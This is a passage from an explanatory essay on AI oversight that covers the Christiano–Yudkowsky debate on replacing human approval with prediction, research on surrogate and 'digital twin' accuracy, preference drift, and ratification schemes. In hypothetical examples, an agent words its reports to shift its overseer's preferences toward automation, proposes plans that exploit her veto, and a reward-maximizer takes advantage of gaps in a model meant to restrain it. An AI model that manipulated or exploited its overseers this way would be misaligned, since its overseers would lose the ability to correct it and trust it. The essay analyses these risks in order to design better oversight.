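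In a comment on the 2016 page, he agreed that such dispositions don't fix themselves and proposed a system that defers to actual or hypothetical human judgments about them. Such a system already has to defer to people about what is valuable, and he thought the same techniques would work for blackmail and priors. He also wrote that the robustness needed for more ordinary problems seemed to rule out the simulation scenario.

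Deferring to a person's hypothetical judgments works when the predictor has evidence of how she would judge. Without that evidence, the predictor has to rely on its prior.

### The tenth barrel

Yudkowsky illustrated this gap with ten barrels that a person can look into and an AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls. The AI predicts "red" again, and the person protests that red is nothing like white.

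If the AI began by treating every share of red barrels, from none to all, as equally likely, then after n red barrels in a row it should put the chance that the next one is red at (n + 1)/(n + 2). For the tenth barrel, this is 10/11, or about 91%. "Red" was therefore the sensible prediction, even though it was an obvious and bad mistake to the person.

The strong claim therefore depends on the standard for "obviously wrong". If the standard is the person's own judgment, the claim may be true, but it is less reassuring because even a good predictor can make mistakes that the person would find obvious. If the standard is what the data supported, the claim would be more reassuring, but the barrels are a counterexample. Yudkowsky considered the difference between these two standards to be the reason for keeping people in the loop.

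In the city, the head of procurement might have approved nine contracts that hand routine work, such as checking invoices or planning bin collections, to a supplier's software. The tenth would let the software decide which emergency calls get an ambulance. She considers this a different kind of question, but the nine approvals alone don't show which decisions she would refuse to hand over. A predictor trained on what people write about emergency services would probably detect the difference. The barrels better fit cases where such indirect evidence is missing or misleading.

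Christiano didn't return to the barrels in his last comment in the exchange. His closest answer is his argument on Arbital for labelling a random share of live cases. He writes that a human-level learner under this oversight is unlikely to behave predictably badly because of spurious correlations in its training data, such as "barrels contain red balls". Once someone has opened a few white barrels, the learner can adjust. As with the fifty-year lease, this is little help if the first white barrel is the catastrophic one.

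The AI could also use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask. It gave the tenth barrel a 9% chance of not being red, so a rule to ask whenever that chance is at least 1% would have caught the mistake. By the same formula, the AI would have asked about each of the first 99 barrels and then stopped. If the first white barrel had been the 150th, the AI would have missed it.

### A warning that comes once in a hundred rounds

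Yudkowsky's lesser concern was that small errors would add up. He imagined a genie that has people check a plan ten times, each from a different angle. Suppose the head of procurement has an independent 30% chance of noticing a flaw at each check. The chance that she notices it at least once is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, but a genie that replaces each check with her most likely response would predict that she misses it every time. Yudkowsky thought this exact case unlikely because someone who misses a flaw from one angle tends to miss it from others, so the genie that consults real people would probably fail too.

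He found a rare warning more plausible. Suppose she has a 1% chance in each round of saying something important, such as "we are becoming too dependent on this supplier". The chance that she says it at least once in 100 rounds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Suppose a person has a 1% chance of giving a warning in each round. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer will predict no warning every time. It will be right in about 99% of rounds but miss every warning, and over 1,000 rounds the real person would almost certainly have given at least one.

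Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a warning becomes more likely with each silent round. If she is certain to give it exactly once in 100 rounds, and each round is equally likely, the chance that she gives it in the next round is 2% after 50 silent rounds and 10% after 90. After 99 it is 100%, so leaving the warning out then would be a glaring error.

But this works only if the predictor estimates what she would say after living through the silent rounds. If it estimates what she would say when called in without that history, the chance may stay at 1%. Yudkowsky added that a system that understands people only partly could easily make this error. He also said there might be a gradual decline over a million simulated rounds, with no final one.

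The outcome also depends on how the system turns a probability into an answer. It could sample, giving a warning at random in 1% of rounds, or it could flag any round with at least a 1% chance of a strong objection. The table assumes that rounds are independent and that the real chance of a warning is 1%.

| What the system does each round | Chance of at least one warning in 100 rounds | Extra human answers |
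|---|---|---|
| Asks the real person | 63% | 100 |
| Uses the likeliest answer | 0% | 0 |
| Samples, with the chance correctly estimated at 1% | 63% | 0 |
| Samples, with the chance wrongly estimated at 0.1% | 9.5% | 0 |
| Flags any 1% chance of a strong objection | All 100 rounds flagged | Up to 100 |

Sampling restores the warning only if the predictor estimates its small probability correctly, which is hard to check. In 1,000 real answers, the city would expect about ten warnings if the true rate is 1% and one if it is 0.1%. At ten spot-checks a year, collecting that many answers would take 100 years. Sampling also reproduces her rare mistakes. If she would carelessly accept a ruinous contract 1% of the time, about 1% of the sampled answers would also be yes. A predictor that always gives the most likely answer would omit both the careless yes and the warning.

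Christiano had suggested something like the flag before Yudkowsky raised this case. He thought a classifier trained to find orders with a 1% chance of drawing a vigorous objection could catch most of the orders people really would object to. Unlike sampling, the classifier reacts to a small chance of a strong objection without acting on a small chance of careless approval.

But if the city asks her about every flagged round, the pseudo-genie becomes a genie again for those rounds. The flag would be more useful if it included the predicted objection, since she might then recognise a problem she would rarely have noticed unprompted. A fixed threshold also misses small risks that add up over many rounds. If the chance that she would warn is 0.5% in each round, no round gets flagged, but there is a 39% chance that she would have warned at least once in 100 rounds. The system could add up the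 chances over related rounds and consult her when the total reaches, say, 10%.

Christiano meant his classifier for predicted human orders. He thought a system should never optimise its plans to avoid being classified as objectionable, and he warned that something might go wrong if it did.

### What they agreed on

Yudkowsky thought he and Christiano were probably "on mostly the same page" about the weak claim. He also accepted most of Christiano's broader point, that an AI that works well with people in the loop could work with very little human involvement if its predictions were good enough. But he said the predictions had to be actually accurate, not just reasonable given the data so far. He thought that if people knew a genie could reliably predict all its orders, converting it to run with little human involvement would probably take much less work than building it had.

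Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether anyone would have such a genie. Yudkowsky expected that most genies people would want to build could not make reliably accurate predictions at the most critical moments, so the conversion would fail there. He thought complete coverage might require examining a programmer's brain at the molecular level. Christiano hoped that very powerful systems would predict accurately in the situations that actually arise, and thought much cruder predictions would prevent most of the really bad failures. Neither offered measurements.

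In his last comment, Christiano said he cared about the point because it gave a fairly clear research path from a safe genie to one that needs little human involvement. He had earlier called it "one step of ten" in his approach. Yudkowsky suspected a deeper difference, which was that Christiano didn't share his sense that enough minor-seeming flaws add up to disaster. He compared building a safe superhuman AI to building a space shuttle that explodes if one O-ring is at the wrong temperature. Christiano attributed most of their practical disagreements to different approaches to research rather than different levels of optimism.

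### Imitators that ask for help

Later work gives some of these arguments a mathematical form. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a program that learns to act like a person, whom it can consult at any time. It reviews an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that an imitator's errors can compound. If the imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations the person would get into, its errors over T steps can reach T²ε, because one mistake can lead to situations the person would never have been in. With an error rate of 0.1% and 20 steps, this bound is 0.4, compared with 0.02 if the errors only added up.

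Their imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the person with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives the head of procurement a 90% chance of accepting a bid and a 10% chance of refusing it, while another gives 60% and 40%. The imitator accepts with 60% probability, refuses with 10%, and asks her with the remaining 30%. For the tenth barrel, it would always ask if one plausible model gave "red" a probability of 100% and another gave "white" 100%.

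Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator queries the person less and less often, and that events that would be very unlikely with the person in charge remain unlikely with the imitator. A thousand rounds without a warning could be one such event. The bound is loose, though, and tightens only slowly as the event becomes rarer.

In a toy simulation, the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, and a simple program played the human expert. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the expert an average of about 487 times per run while making roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

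The proofs require the true model of the person to be among the candidates from the start, which the paper describes as unrealistic in many settings. The result about unlikely events also requires that the person's answers not depend on who chose the earlier actions. Yudkowsky's objection about unlived rounds describes a case where the answers would depend on who chose them.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes Christiano's condition on his classifier look more important. It considers an agent that maximises a reward but is penalised for departing from a predictive model of a trusted person. Developers commonly train language models this way. In an unfamiliar situation, the predictive model has to give some probability to actions the person would never take, because the data can't rule them out. If it gives a terrible action a probability of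 one in 1,000, an agent that samples from the model will rarely take that action, but an agent that maximises reward can take it every time, with a penalty of only about 10 bits.

The paper's main theorem is that after any unprecedented event with a short description, some policy earns nearly the maximum reward at a small total penalty, however cautious the person was. For any program that models the person, there is a slightly longer one that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward. The person's past behaviour fits both programs, just as nine red barrels fit both "always red" and "red nine times, then white". More data helps little, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

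Christiano argued that wrong predictions don't usually lead a system to pursue an alien goal with determination. The theorem applies when a separate search for reward exploits the predictor's uncertainty, so it doesn't contradict his claim for a system that only follows predicted instructions. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with such a penalty and found that it exploited the fact that the predictive model rarely rules out simple behaviours. They describe the results as bad but not catastrophic.

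"RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" argues that keeping an advanced agent close to a model that predicts a trusted person's actions does not reliably control the agent. It proposes replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain as the baseline. In theory this avoids the problem, but the ideal version takes too much computation to run, and there is no way yet to test it in practice.

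## How well human decisions can be predicted

Medical researchers have the kind of figures that the debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky lacked, because doctors often need to know what an unconscious patient would have wanted. Most US states direct doctors to a surrogate, a person the patient named or the next of kin, who is meant to choose as the patient would have.

### Relatives who predict patients' wishes

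Researchers test surrogates on hypothetical cases. They might ask a woman whether she would want doctors to restart her heart if a stroke had left her in a coma, and separately ask her husband to predict her answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review, pooled 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than next of kin, and earlier conversations about the patient's wishes didn't improve accuracy.

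Studies disagree about whether surrogates predict a patient's wishes better after discussing them with the patient. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies in which surrogates' accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. In at least two of them, surrogates who had heard the patient's views predicted better. But *I Wish I Knew* describes research in which such discussions only made surrogates less likely to answer "don't know", so they may have become more confident without becoming more accurate. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates wanted to respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside.

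It's hard to judge 68% without knowing how accurate a stranger would be. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, built a crude rule from research on the opinions of Americans in general. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance that they will afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and not otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, which were probably easier than average, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%, so knowing the patient gave surrogates no measurable advantage. However, the rule is always wrong about a patient who would want treatment even in a permanent coma.

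### Simulations of named individuals

Language models can combine both kinds of evidence, since they have absorbed a great deal about people in general and can also read a record of one person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, and answered it again two weeks later. The researchers then gave a language model one person's record, without the answers it had to predict, and told it to respond as that person. They have since revised the paper using a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, with these results:

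| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

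Knowing a person's age, sex, race and politics made predictions about one percentage point more accurate than guessing the most common answer. The interview and survey added another twelve points. But they gave no advantage in five economic games, where participants decided how to share or invest real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations were off by 0.27 to 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone. When participants repeated the games, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. Three of the researchers later co-founded a company that develops such simulations.

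*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025) describes simulations built from questionnaires. Its public dataset covers 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and other traits. Each person's "digital twin" is a language model with that person's answers in its prompt. In the first tests, the twins were about 72% accurate, but nobody had compared them with a model given only demographics.

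*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared digital twins, each built from 500 of a person's earlier answers, with models given less information. The same people took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job. Each prediction's accuracy was 1 minus the ratio of the error to the range of the scale, so predicting 6 when someone answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, a model with only demographics 0.746, a model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. Using the 500 answers instead of demographics alone improved accuracy by 0.002, which was not statistically significant.

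The twins were somewhat better at ranking people by how they would answer. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for demographics alone. Suppose two colleagues rate a proposal 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point on both ratings, but only the second correctly predicts which colleague likes the proposal more. An agent choosing between garages needs a correct ranking, while an agent deciding whether an order is acceptable also needs the predicted ratings themselves to be accurate.

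Park and colleagues found that personal data improved predictions considerably, while Peng and colleagues found almost no benefit. One likely reason is that Park's data was more closely related to the questions being predicted. Park's interviews contained direct answers to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Peng's participants faced new studies on many topics, some of them far from anything in the questionnaire. Model age probably matters less, since performance remained modest when Peng and colleagues also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro.

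In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) doubts the value of similar tools for patients. He argues that if a person's emails or posts show what she wants, doctors can read them, and if they don't, the model relies on what similar people want. This understates what inference can do, because the simulations in Park's study also worked out answers that nobody had stated. For instance, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. But when a person's records neither state nor imply what she wants, an agent does lack evidence specific to her.

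Models can be much better at predicting groups than individuals. Stanford (2025) reported on a project by Hewitt and colleagues in which GPT-4 simulated Americans' responses to 476 experimental treatments, such as messages meant to change behaviour. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones at 0.85. This sort of prediction may be good enough if the city wants to know which of two letters will persuade more residents to recycle, but it is little help in predicting whether the head of procurement will accept a particular bid.

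### Comparing a predictor with the person's own consistency

When participants in Park's study retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answers only 79.5% of the time. Some had misread a question, some had no firm opinion, and a few had presumably changed their minds. A predictor that matches 72.8% of their answers is therefore closer to the best possible result than it looks.

Researchers often divide a simulation's accuracy by the participants' own consistency, which here gives 92%. On this measure the early twins scored 88%, and the 2024 version of Park's simulations about 85%. But predicting the most common answer for everyone would score 75%, so it is more informative to measure the improvement over that baseline. Here the simulation covered 13.5 of the 20.2 percentage points between the baseline and the participants' own consistency, or about two thirds.

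A predictor can match a person's decisions more often than the person repeats them, so a person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on prediction accuracy. Suppose the head of procurement has a settled view on every yes-or-no question but gives the opposite answer by accident 11% of the time. If she answers the same questions twice, her answers will agree about 80% of the time, since 0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80. A predictor that knew all her settled views would match her answers 89% of the time.

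The city could measure her consistency by mixing 200 files she has already decided into her usual reviews. If she repeats her decision in 180 of them, a single disagreement with the predictor is weak evidence that the predictor is wrong. Repeated disagreements about the same kind of purchase are much stronger evidence, because accidental errors would not cluster like that.

### What a good average hides

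Another study, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, asked 200 patients and their surrogates about treatment for a stroke, including whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted that answer with 96% accuracy. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so always predicting "yes" would have been 97.5% accurate. The surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

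Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance, makes the weakness visible. It is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Here patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5% of the time, so they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. That gives κ = (0.96 − 0.951) / 0.049, or about 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the hardest scenario, about joining an experimental trial, κ was −0.02.

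Approvals are often as lopsided as the stroke answers. If the head of procurement would refuse 5% of the city's million purchases, a predictor that always predicts approval is 95% accurate but misses all 50,000 refusals. A predictor that catches 80% of the refusals and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable orders is 97.1% accurate. That is only about two percentage points higher, but it catches 40,000 more purchases she would refuse. The city should therefore measure the share of refusals the predictor catches as well as its accuracy.

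Accuracy also varies between people and questions. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), performance reached about 0.75 for people with common patterns of answers on questions where most people agree, and declined as answers became more varied or respondents more unusual. Peng's twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues, who had richer data, found smaller gaps in accuracy by education and income, no larger than the gaps in how consistently those groups answered.

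### When one predictor makes the same mistake everywhere

A human purchasing office makes many mistakes, but different officials tend to make different ones. If one predictor handles every order, a single misunderstanding can affect thousands of them. Suppose it estimates the highest price the head of procurement would accept for each of 10,000 orders, and each estimate has an average error of zero and a standard deviation of $100. If the errors have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

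$100 × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)),

where n is the number of orders.

| Correlation between errors | Typical size of the total error | Independent estimates that would be equally reliable on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | about $100,000 | 99 |
| 0.1 | about $316,000 | 10 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | 1 |

The accuracy of a single estimate is the same in every row. When the errors are independent, overestimates and underestimates mostly cancel. When the errors have a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 estimates together are about as reliable as ten independent ones, and adding more orders hardly helps.

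The digital twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that polling about ten real people would be roughly as accurate as the twins. Adding thousands more twins would not remove the error, because they all use the same language model. Their answers were closer to what the model gave without personal information than to the answers of the people they represented. Richer records reduced this problem in Park's study, where the best simulations matched the actual person's answers 73% of the time and the generic model's 64% of the time.

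Shared errors can also be biased in one direction. Peng's twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the real participants, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. An agent with the same bias would overestimate how readily its overseer accepts automation. If the overseer is a committee, the predictor may also miss disagreements among its members. For example, five simulated members might all vote for a contract that the real committee would have passed by three votes to two. The twins' answers varied less than the real participants' answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes. The Pew Research Center, which runs opinion polls, likewise reports that AI estimates understate disagreement and stereotype groups.

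Clustered errors can do more harm than the same number of scattered ones. If the agent wrongly rejects 500 bids scattered among thousands of firms, each firm can try again, but if all 500 come from small local builders, some may go out of business. But one correction after a spot-check can fix a repeated error everywhere, whereas scattered errors have no common cause to remove.

### Why predictions go stale

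An accurate predictor of a person's decisions can become inaccurate when the person's preferences change. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies that followed 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences. An earlier review, cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, had put the share of patients who changed at around 30%.

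Part of the difference comes from asking more often. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answer rose by about seven percentage points with each additional assessment. Someone with an independent 10% chance of answering differently at each follow-up has a 19% chance of showing a change over two follow-ups and a 47% chance over six. But the changes were also associated with patients' health, mood and understanding of their illness, so they often reflected a change in the patient's situation rather than noise.

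Some preferences are steadier than others. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks. The importance they placed on being comfortable stayed stable for 86% of them, but the importance they placed on extending life stayed stable for only 61%. A single expiry date for everything the predictor has learned would therefore make little sense. The head of procurement might want reliable ambulances for her whole career but change her mind every budget year about whether to lease them.

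New options cause a different problem, because the record may contain nothing comparable. Peng's twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that their training data probably described, but they did not reproduce one in a new experiment. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports that a simulation came within about two percentage points of real polls on presidential approval and voting intention, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. The report comes from a company that sells surveys of real people. However, GPT-4 predicted average effects about as well in experiments published after its training as in those published before. Prediction is harder when the question is new and the answer depends on the individual.

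The agent's outputs can also change the person whose decisions it predicts. *Heterogeneity and changes in preferences for dying at home* describes an experiment with 183 people from Dutch choirs and music associations. After reading or watching stories about places to die, participants became more negative about dying at home and more positive about hospices. The stories may have informed them, swayed them, or both. An agent that writes the summaries its overseer reads can have the same effect. If it always emphasizes the savings from long contracts and the paperwork for short ones, she may come to prefer long contracts. The predictor would then become more accurate because the summaries had made her judgment less independent.

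### Whose preferences count when the agent can change them

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this problem. In a standard Markov decision process (MDP), an agent moves between states by taking actions, and one fixed reward function scores each move. A Dynamic Reward MDP instead has a family of reward functions, one for each set of preferences θ that a person might have. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that someone with preferences θ assigns to taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. People with different preferences can score the same move differently, and the agent's actions can influence which preferences a person has later.

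Suppose the head of procurement rates mixed contracts, in which officials keep some decisions, at 0.7 a year and fully automated ones at 0.3. The agent could respect this for five years. Or it could sign automated contracts immediately and word its reports so that from the second year she rates them at 0.9. Which course scores higher depends on whose ratings count:

| Ratings that count | Five years of mixed contracts | Automated contracts with steering |
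|---|---|---|
| Her views today | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Her views in each year | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Her views at the end | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Two of the three standards reward the agent for changing her mind. Counting only her current views removes that reward, which is the protection Byrnes described in approval-direction. But it would commit the agent to her old opinion even if she later had good reasons to change it, such as five years of excellent results in a neighbouring city. The agent could instead update to her latest views before each decision. It would then have no reason to steer her, but the wording of last year's reports could still have shaped those views.

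A stricter standard would allow a change only if she would endorse it both before and after. In the example, she prefers mixed contracts now and would prefer automated ones later, so neither counts as an improvement on the other. An agent with this rule would often do nothing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* compares eight plausible standards and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Even perfect predictions of what she would endorse wouldn't settle which standard to use.

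### Where a fresh answer adds information

For one isolated purchase, the agent should ask the head of procurement if the expected loss from not asking is greater than the cost of her time. If the predictor gives a probability p that she would approve, and acting against her wishes would cost L, the expected loss is (1 − p) × L. Suppose asking her takes $10 worth of her time. For an order of printer paper with p = 95% and L = $40, the expected loss is $2, so the agent should buy the paper without asking. For a road contract with p = 99% and L = $200,000, the expected loss is $2,000, so the agent should ask, even though approval is more likely.

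Asking about the paper is worthwhile when the same error could affect many orders. If one doubt, such as whether she would accept unrecycled paper, applies to 5,000 orders a year, the expected loss is $10,000, and a single question may settle it. The agent should therefore ask early about a new type of purchase, even a cheap one, and can then rely on prediction for later purchases of that type until something changes.

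The evidence favours relying on prediction for routine choices where people mostly agree, the overseer's views are steady, and her record covers similar cases. Her answer adds most when the option is new, her circumstances have recently changed, or her known views differ from most people's. The calculation is also least trustworthy in these cases, because the predictor may be wrong about p, as with the tenth barrel.

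Asking is less informative when she has no firm view. If she would accept either of two similar desks and picks differently each week, one more answer barely improves the prediction. But people's answers can also change on important questions, as the patients' views about extending life did. Murali and colleagues recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, rather than relying on wishes recorded earlier.

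None of these studies asked people to approve an AI agent's actions, so the city can't use their percentages to decide how many of its purchases to leave to prediction. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) similarly argues that existing tests show how well twins reproduce answers people have already given, but not how many future survey questions researchers could safely stop asking people.

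## Ratification of predicted choices by real people

Ratification suits decisions that the city's agent can't predict reliably. Because the agent signs nothing until the head of procurement accepts its draft, a wrong prediction that she notices causes a delay instead of a bad contract. It also works for the first case of its kind, so she would see the fifty-year lease before anyone signed it.

She can't ratify a million purchases individually. But if the agent grouped them into 200 plans a year, she could spend about a working day on each plan. The average plan would cover 5,000 purchases, so she would approve rules and totals and never read about most of the orders.

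### The Last Judge

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that an AI far more capable than people should begin by predicting what all of humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In one example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls choosing A Fred's decision and choosing B his "volition". The AI would make such corrections for everyone and act where the corrected wishes strongly agree. Yudkowsky presented the proposal as work in progress and wrote that he might scrap it within a year.

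He then asked whether the programmers should look at the predicted outcome before irrevocably starting the AI. They could appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. When a reader worried that the AI might coerce people, he replied that it could in theory do terrible things, but only if the Last Judge said yes first.

Yudkowsky wasn't certain that the plan needed a judge, and he expected one to be hard to set up safely. His general rule was to trust nothing until you see that it works better than you do. By this rule, the programmers should not launch the AI until it was significantly better than they were at checking whether such an AI works sensibly.

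Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a stricter version, in which the programmers learn only that the answer was 0. The volunteer judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0. The programmers then can't use the judge's objections to rewrite the future to their own taste. The city has no reason to be so strict, because the head of procurement is supposed to shape its purchasing. If she rejects the winter plan, her reasons help the agent draft a better one.

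### How much a series of refusals can steer

Yudkowsky thought the programmers had no right to adjust a running system's conclusions, which he regarded as a way of taking over the world. But he thought they could always decline to launch the system, or let a Last Judge decide whether to launch it. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. In his view, refusing to launch it leaves humanity no worse off than before.

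However, if the programmers can reject one outcome after another until they see one they like, they have chosen it. Yudkowsky measured this influence over the future in bits, where choosing among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. He would allow at least three tries, or about 1.6 bits. Sixteen tries would be 4 bits, and he thought people should be extremely reluctant to go that far. He also thought a team whose first attempt failed should rethink its whole strategy before trying again.

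His figure counts three results, one for each attempt the team might accept. If the team can also reject all three, there are four possible results, or 2 bits. With 20 yes-or-no answers, a person could pick out one plan from about a million.

These are upper limits. If the head of procurement accepts 99% of plans, her answers carry only about 0.08 bits of information each, on average. A rare refusal may still prevent a disaster, so the number of bits doesn't measure how valuable her review is.

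### The past's veto over the future

Yudkowsky's main worry about the judge was that it would give the past a veto over the future. He imagined showing the America of 2000 to people from 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thought most of them would be disgusted by interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. A judge from 1800 could have prevented changes that most people now consider progress. He expected that even a very good future would contain something that would horrify people today.

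In one example Yudkowsky gave of a future a judge might face, infants don't grow into human adults, because people have decided to follow only the wishes found in the infants' own minds. The judge sees the grieving parents, reads the learned moral arguments for the practice, and has to decide whether to shut down the AI. Yudkowsky didn't expect this future, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten such questions, he wouldn't answer them all correctly.

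An example on Arbital illustrates the same problem with ancient Greeks as the programmers. If they look at the predicted future, they may cancel it because it has no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a fault in their program may turn the world into paperclips.

This problem gets more serious the further a prediction goes beyond the person's current views. Yudkowsky called this gap the distance of a prediction. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the prediction. At a medium distance, she would need extended education and argument first. At a long distance, she would find the prediction incomprehensible. A refusal is good evidence of a mistake at a short distance, but at a long distance she might refuse even a perfect prediction.

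Most of the city's purchasing plans are a short distance from what she would accept today. An exception would be a plan that relies on a prediction that she will prefer fully automated contracts after five more years of experience. She may refuse it today even if the prediction is right. Her refusal does little harm if the agent can ask again later, whereas a refusal by Yudkowsky's judge might end the whole project. Yudkowsky also thought that people helping each other should stay close to what the other person would readily accept. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

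### Bostrom's preview

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats ratification as a basic design choice, alongside an AI's goals, its decision theory and its way of weighing evidence. In his example, an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) predicts what would happen if people ran a second system that would carry out humanity's extrapolated volition.

The operator might explore the prediction through pictures of the future from the oracle, the number of sentient beings and their average, highest and lowest well-being, and the life stories of a few people picked at random. The oracle could also point out things that the operator hadn't thought to ask about but would consider relevant. If the preview shows a ruined future, the team can scrap the code.

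Bostrom also sees disadvantages in a preview. Rival groups might agree to an impartial procedure while nobody knows the verdict, then fight over it once they can see who loses. Sponsors might lose their resolve if they saw what sacrifices morality required. And if people could send back every draft they disliked, the future might fit their present tastes too closely and leave no room for surprise or growth. He concludes that a preview is prudent on balance, but suggests giving the reviewer a simple veto rather than control over every detail. She might be able to use it only a few times before the entire project was aborted.

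*Superintelligence 25*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, argues that these costs are tiny compared with the benefit of catching a catastrophe. If the rival groups need to be uncertain about who will win, the designers could add randomness. The notes treat feasibility as a more serious concern, because an AI that has failed to learn someone's subtler values probably can't tell which parts of the future she would object to.

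According to *Superintelligence 15*, from the same reading group, a preview helps when the AI knows that some feature might bother the reviewer but isn't sure whether it would. For example, an agent that suspects the head of procurement cares about repairs can mention that the laptop contract doesn't include them. An agent that has never connected repairs with her preferences may leave this out of the summary. She could realistically think to ask about repairs herself, but nobody could think of every question to ask about the future of humanity.

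Waiting for consent also takes time, and agents that don't wait may outcompete those that do. *Superintelligence 25* adds that human review seems feasible only while a lot of human labour is available for each AI. It might work for one system that a team checks before launch, but not for trillions of agents that think faster than people.

### What a yes-or-no vote guarantees

Suppose the preview is accurate and the head of procurement understands it perfectly. The agenda-setter model, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal developed in the 1970s to study votes on public spending, shows how much the power to approve or reject a proposal would then protect her. In the model, one side makes a proposal, and the other can only accept it or keep the status quo.

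Imagine that the city has ten districts and its own workers clear the snow in all of them. The head of procurement would like to give four districts to a contractor, and dislikes any other number in proportion to its distance from four. With an ideal of v and a fallback of f if she refuses, she accepts a proposal x when

|x − v| ≤ |f − v|,

assuming that she says yes to a tie. Here v is 4 and f is 0, so she accepts anything up to 8.

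An agent that wants to give away all ten districts would therefore propose eight. She says yes but gains nothing, because eight is as far from her ideal as zero. Her vote guarantees only that the result won't be worse for her than the status quo.

An agent can also miss her ideal without trying to exploit her. Suppose it predicts that she wants seven districts and proposes seven, but her ideal is four. She accepts because seven is closer to four than zero is. The agent may then wrongly treat her yes as confirmation of its prediction, although she would have given the same answer with any ideal of 3.5 or more.

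The table shows how the result changes with her options and with what happens if she refuses.

| What she can do | Result if the agent wants 10 | Result if the agent predicts 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes or no, with a fallback of 0 | 8 | 7 |
| Say yes or no, with a fallback of 2 | 6 | She refuses, leaving 2 |
| Say yes or no, when refusal means no snow clearing at all | 10 | 7 |
| Choose between 2, 5 and 8 | 5 | 5 |
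| Amend the proposal | 4 | 4 |

Amendments let her get exactly what she wants, but only if she knows what that is and has time to work it out. Choosing from a menu takes less effort, but the menu's value depends on who writes it. An agent aiming for ten districts could offer her only eight, nine or ten. The city could prevent this by requiring widely spaced options or by having someone else write one of them.

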